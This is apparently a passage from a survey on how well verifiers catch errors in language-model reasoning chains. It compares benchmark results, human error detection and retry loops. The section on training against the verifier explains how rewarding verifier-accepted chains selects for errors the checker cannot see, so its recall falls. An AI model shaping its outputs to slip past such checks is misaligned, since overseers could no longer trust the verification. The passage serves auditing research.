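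Questions with known answers provide a rougher test, since a solution with a wrong answer must contain an error. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, had a panel of language models look for errors in 1,920 solutions to competition problems. The panel flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, or 97%. It also flagged 505 of the 1,536 with right answers, and the researchers did not check how many of those flags were justified. A flag anywhere in a solution counted, so the panel may have missed the mistake that led to the wrong answer in some of the 372. The test also doesn't measure recall for errors that leave the answer unchanged.

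### Three sets of labelled chains

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from primary-school to olympiad level, written by 12 models from the Qwen and Llama families. At each level, the team started with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Experts with doctoral-level training then marked the first error in each solution. They hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions.

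Three experts judged each chain. If they disagreed, the team brought in one or two more and discarded the chain if no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of the chains. The disputed errors were probably among the subtlest, so a verifier's recall on the remaining chains probably overstates the share of errors it would catch. The chains are also short, averaging between five and nine steps.

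DeltaBench has longer chains, averaging 4,418 tokens. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 chains on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning from three models trained to reason at length. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, 16 per chain on average, and people with master's degrees or doctorates labelled each section. Automatic checks had already selected chains likely to contain errors, so DeltaBench can't show how common errors are.

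*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used stronger models and harder problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps. The labelling took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. Most problems require a proof or another open-ended response, so a verifier can't simply check the final answer.

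The annotators rejected any step that built on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification, which brought the total to 780 wrong steps, or 42%. If one false lemma makes nine later steps wrong, a verifier that rejects all ten is counted as catching ten errors, so it could have high recall for wrong steps and still miss many separate mistakes.

#### Where the scores stand

A good score on ProcessBench is weak evidence that a verifier will catch subtler errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a specialised verifier, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify at finding the first error. Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. These scores are the harmonic mean of success on faulty chains and on error-free ones. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers failed because they marked nearly every step as correct.

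Even a strong verifier is better at detecting an error than at locating it. GPT-5 scored 89.5 at deciding whether a Hard2Verify solution contained any error, but 69.7 at identifying the first one. Asking it to label every step, then taking the first step it rejected, raised the score for identifying the first error to 75.7.

In August 2026, Wang, Singh and colleagues reported newer results on labelling every step in Hard2Verify. They tested single models and "juries", in which several models list errors independently and then debate the lists. The last column is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps flagged and the share of correct steps accepted.

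| Verifier | Recall | Precision | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.5% | 81.7% | 73.7 |
| Jury of five smaller open-weight models | 77.4% | 78.3% | 80.8 |
| Jury of GPT-5.4 and four other large models | 87.1% | 77.5% | 84.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on its own, so adding four other models made almost no difference. For weaker models, the jury's advantage came mostly from higher recall. Pooling every model's flags gave most of the same benefit. A majority vote cut recall to between 38% and 63%, because the models seldom flagged exactly the same step.

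Progress on DeltaBench looks slower. The best model in early 2025, GPT-4-turbo, had a recall of 57%, a precision of 37% and an average F1 of 40.8. In the 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.4 and a jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 47.9. (The ARES results on DeltaBench in an earlier section use a different kind of F1, so they aren't comparable.)

He and colleagues also found that general-purpose models got worse at finding errors as chains grew from about 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. Most models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising bad choices of strategy. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own chains than on those of other models. A single recall figure is therefore an average over a particular mix of error types, chain lengths and the models that wrote the chains, and is likely to differ for another mix.

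Precision transfers even less well, because it depends on how common errors are. The strongest jury in the table wrongly flagged about 18% of correct Hard2Verify steps. At the same rates, in a 200-step chain with four wrong steps, it would flag three or four of the wrong steps and about 35 correct ones, so its precision would fall from 77.5% to about 9%.

### Finding the right error for the right reason

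A verifier can flag the wrong step in a faulty chain of reasoning. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats this as a different kind of failure from accepting the chain. A verifier can also flag the right step for a bad reason, which doesn't help an author fix the error.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often verifiers that correctly rejected a proof also gave a good explanation. Experts analysed 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems, and distinguished fatal errors from easily repaired ones. They read past the first error because it is often minor and the fatal one comes later. Another language model then compared each verifier's explanation with the expert's.

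DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.8% with an explanation that matched the expert's well enough. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, the figures were 73.3% and 55.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Across all 11 settings and models, counting only rejections with a sound explanation lowered the rejection rate for invalid proofs by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

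These figures probably understate recall on ordinary proofs. To find informative cases, Kong and colleagues kept proofs that had received inconsistent verdicts from an earlier verifier and removed those that were easy to judge. ProcessBench has the opposite bias because its team discarded cases on which the experts disagreed.

### Errors in research mathematics

Barkallah and colleagues built two tests for their method of splitting proofs into modules. For the first, ArxivMathGradingBench, they searched for mathematics papers posted online between 2023 and 2025 whose authors had later announced a correction to a specific result. One author, for example, wrote that the proof of a lemma was wrong, that the error affected the main result, and that nobody knew whether the result was true. The team checked the candidates by hand until it had 100 papers with 109 known errors.

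The verifier received the whole paper and had to list the locations of any errors. The modular method and a plain judge both used GPT-5.4 mini. After eight runs each, both still missed roughly 40% of the known errors, although the modular method found somewhat more. With 109 known errors, a recall of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

Both methods also flagged several places per paper that matched no announced correction. Some of these flags may be real errors that the authors never noticed or never mentioned, so the measured precision is a lower bound. The recall figure may be too high, because a flag counted as a match if it named the right lemma or theorem, even if the objection had nothing to do with the real mistake. Some of the corrected papers may also have been in GPT-5.4 mini's training data, which would make the errors easier to find.

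The second test, FirstProofGradingBench, requires the audit to give the right reason for its verdict. Its proofs come from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and referee the proofs that AI systems write. The team began with 39 proofs from four systems. It dropped one system whose proofs had very many errors, then kept only proofs that the referees had unanimously rated either essentially flawless or in need of major revision. That left 16 proofs, of which three were correct and the other 13 contained 24 errors in total.

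With one run of GPT-5.5, the modular method found about 16 errors (recall 0.66) and a plain judge found about 13 (recall 0.54). Their precision was nearly the same, at 0.77 and 0.76. The sample is so small that a difference of three errors could easily be chance. With more runs, the modular method found about one more error, which raised its recall to 0.71, while the plain judge's recall hardly changed.

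Careful experts do miss errors, as Huang and colleagues found with graded olympiad proofs. Barkallah and colleagues treat the referees' list of 24 errors in the First Proof proofs as complete, which would make precision directly measurable, but some of the flags they count as false could be correct. If so, the list is too short, and the true recall could be higher or lower than 0.66.

### What people miss

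The graders in these studies were experts with plenty of time, unlike most readers of a model's explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one explanation and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. Each explanation justified a model's moral judgement of a situation described in a picture and a short text. Some explanations were clean, and the researchers had planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in the others.

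| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% |
| Missing premise or inference | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Some of the correct reports were probably lucky guesses, since 15.5% of participants reported an error in a clean explanation. If people who missed the planted error guessed at that rate, only about 28% noticed an omission, compared with 63% who noticed a contradiction and 60% who noticed an invented detail. Participants didn't have to say where the error was, so even these estimates may be too high.

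Language models had the same weakness. They detected contradictions and invented details well but omissions much less reliably. Omissions were also the most common type of error when Park and colleagues examined unaltered explanations from six models. In mathematical examples from Hard2Verify, one open-weight verifier accepted a general claim that the author had proved only at a single point. It also accepted an argument that left out one of the cases. A missing step is hard to catch because the reader has to work out what should have been there.

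Confident wording made participants less likely to report an error. The versions differed only in phrases such as "it is evident that" or "likely". Confident wording multiplied the odds of reporting an error by about 0.6 compared with neutral wording. If half of readers would report an error in neutral wording, about 38% would report it in confident wording. Confident wording did not change how much participants agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the model, so an auditor could not have detected the effect by asking them about trust.

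Participants who agreed with the model's verdict tended to trust it more and report fewer errors. It isn't clear which caused which, since noticing an error could also make someone disagree. Participants quickly read short explanations on moral questions, where people may already have strong opinions, so the study's rates don't apply to an expert checking a proof. But an auditor who relies on human readers should measure what share of errors they find too, by planting both omissions and slips.

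### When the author can try again

All these tests use a fixed set of chains. But a developer may have a model retry whenever the verifier rejects its chain, in which case the verifier's recall on single chains overstates the protection it gives.

Suppose a verifier has 70% recall and each faulty chain contains one error, so the verifier accepts a faulty chain 30% of the time. If the model makes five attempts, all of them faulty, and the misses are independent, the verifier rejects all five with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. At least one faulty chain therefore passes with probability 83%. After ten faulty attempts, that probability is 97%. To keep that probability below 5% over five attempts, the verifier would need a recall of about 99%.

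In practice, misses are unlikely to be independent. If the model makes the same mistake on every attempt and the verifier always reacts in the same way, the probability of at least one miss in five attempts stays at 30%. It rises towards 83% if the model makes new errors each time.

Retrying also gives the model more chances to be right. Wang, Singh and colleagues had a model retry the 877 competition solutions that their jury had flagged, with a description of each alleged error. Overall accuracy rose from 80.0% to 88.5%. The retries corrected 181 of the 372 flagged wrong answers and made 18 of the 505 flagged right answers wrong. Retrying is riskiest on questions the model can't solve, because every attempt is then another chance for the audit to miss an error.

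#### Training against the verifier

If a developer rewards a model for chains that the verifier accepts, training favours the errors that the verifier misses. Suppose 70 of every 100 faulty chains contain a calculation error, which the verifier always catches, and the other 30 contain an omission, which it never catches. Its recall is 70%. If training halves the number of calculation errors and leaves the omissions unchanged, the verifier catches 35 of the remaining 65 faulty chains, and its recall falls to 54%. If training removes all the calculation errors, the model makes fewer errors than before, but the verifier catches none of those that remain, so its recall is zero.

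*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of verifiers that check a sequence of chains of reasoning, where later chains can depend on the verifier's past verdicts. For each chain, the verifier either names the first wrong step or accepts the whole chain, and an expert then reveals the right answer. The paper separately counts wrong acceptances, where the verifier misses the first wrong step, and wrong rejections, where it flags an earlier step.

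Suppose the verifier learns by choosing among a million candidate rules, one of which is always right. It can follow the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules drop out, so the verifier makes at most 19 mistakes, however the author chooses its chains. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step can be forced to make 999,999 wrong rejections.

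In that worst case, each rule rejects a different chain and accepts everything else. A verifier that must never wrongly accept a chain has to reject each of these chains when it first appears. A verifier allowed one wrong acceptance can accept everything until the faulty chain appears, and that mistake identifies the correct rule. Tolerating a few wrong acceptances can therefore prevent a huge number of wrong rejections. These limits hold for an author that adapts to the verifier, but only if an expert keeps supplying the right answers, because the verifier can't learn about new kinds of error without new labels.

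The two kinds of mistake have different consequences when a verifier guides a model's writing. After a wrong rejection, the model can propose another step, or the system can give up and answer "I don't know". After a wrong acceptance, the model builds on the error. Suppose a model proposes a correct next step half the time and has to write 20 steps. Without a verifier, it gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier that makes it retry each wrong step, it needs about 40 proposals to get all 20 right. If the verifier accepts every correct step but catches only 70% of wrong ones, each accepted step has a 0.5/0.65 = 77% chance of being right, and all 20 steps are right in only 0.5% of finished chains.

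#### Why old test chains mislead

Balcan and colleagues also show that a verifier trained on chains collected with a perfect verifier can be unprepared for errors that follow its own mistakes. In their construction, a model behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, after which the model often proposes one particular wrong step. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so the training chains almost never contain that wrong step. A learned verifier sometimes rejects a correct step and then has to judge the wrong step without having learned to recognize it. To avoid accepting that error often, it would have to reject a large share of unfamiliar but correct steps. Training on chains written in response to the verifier's own verdicts avoids the problem.

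The same reasoning applies to measuring recall, because test chains collected in advance don't include the errors that a verifier's own mistakes cause. The construction is a worst case, though, and the theory doesn't predict how quickly recall will fall for a real model.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's claims about substances against reference facts and asks the model to revise any that conflict. The verifier caught a smaller share of errors in this loop than on saved text from the model, partly because a model answering afresh may not repeat a claim in a form the verifier can check. The loop repaired 80% to 97% of the errors that the verifier flagged. However, the verifier caught only 19% of errors in the loop about the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms, even after the researchers added a dedicated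 check.

An auditor who allows retries should therefore measure recall on chains from the retry loop, and again after each round of training. The labels for those chains should come from people or models whose verdicts the author has not been trained to satisfy. Otherwise the labelers may miss the same errors as the verifier, and the verifier's recall will look better than it is.
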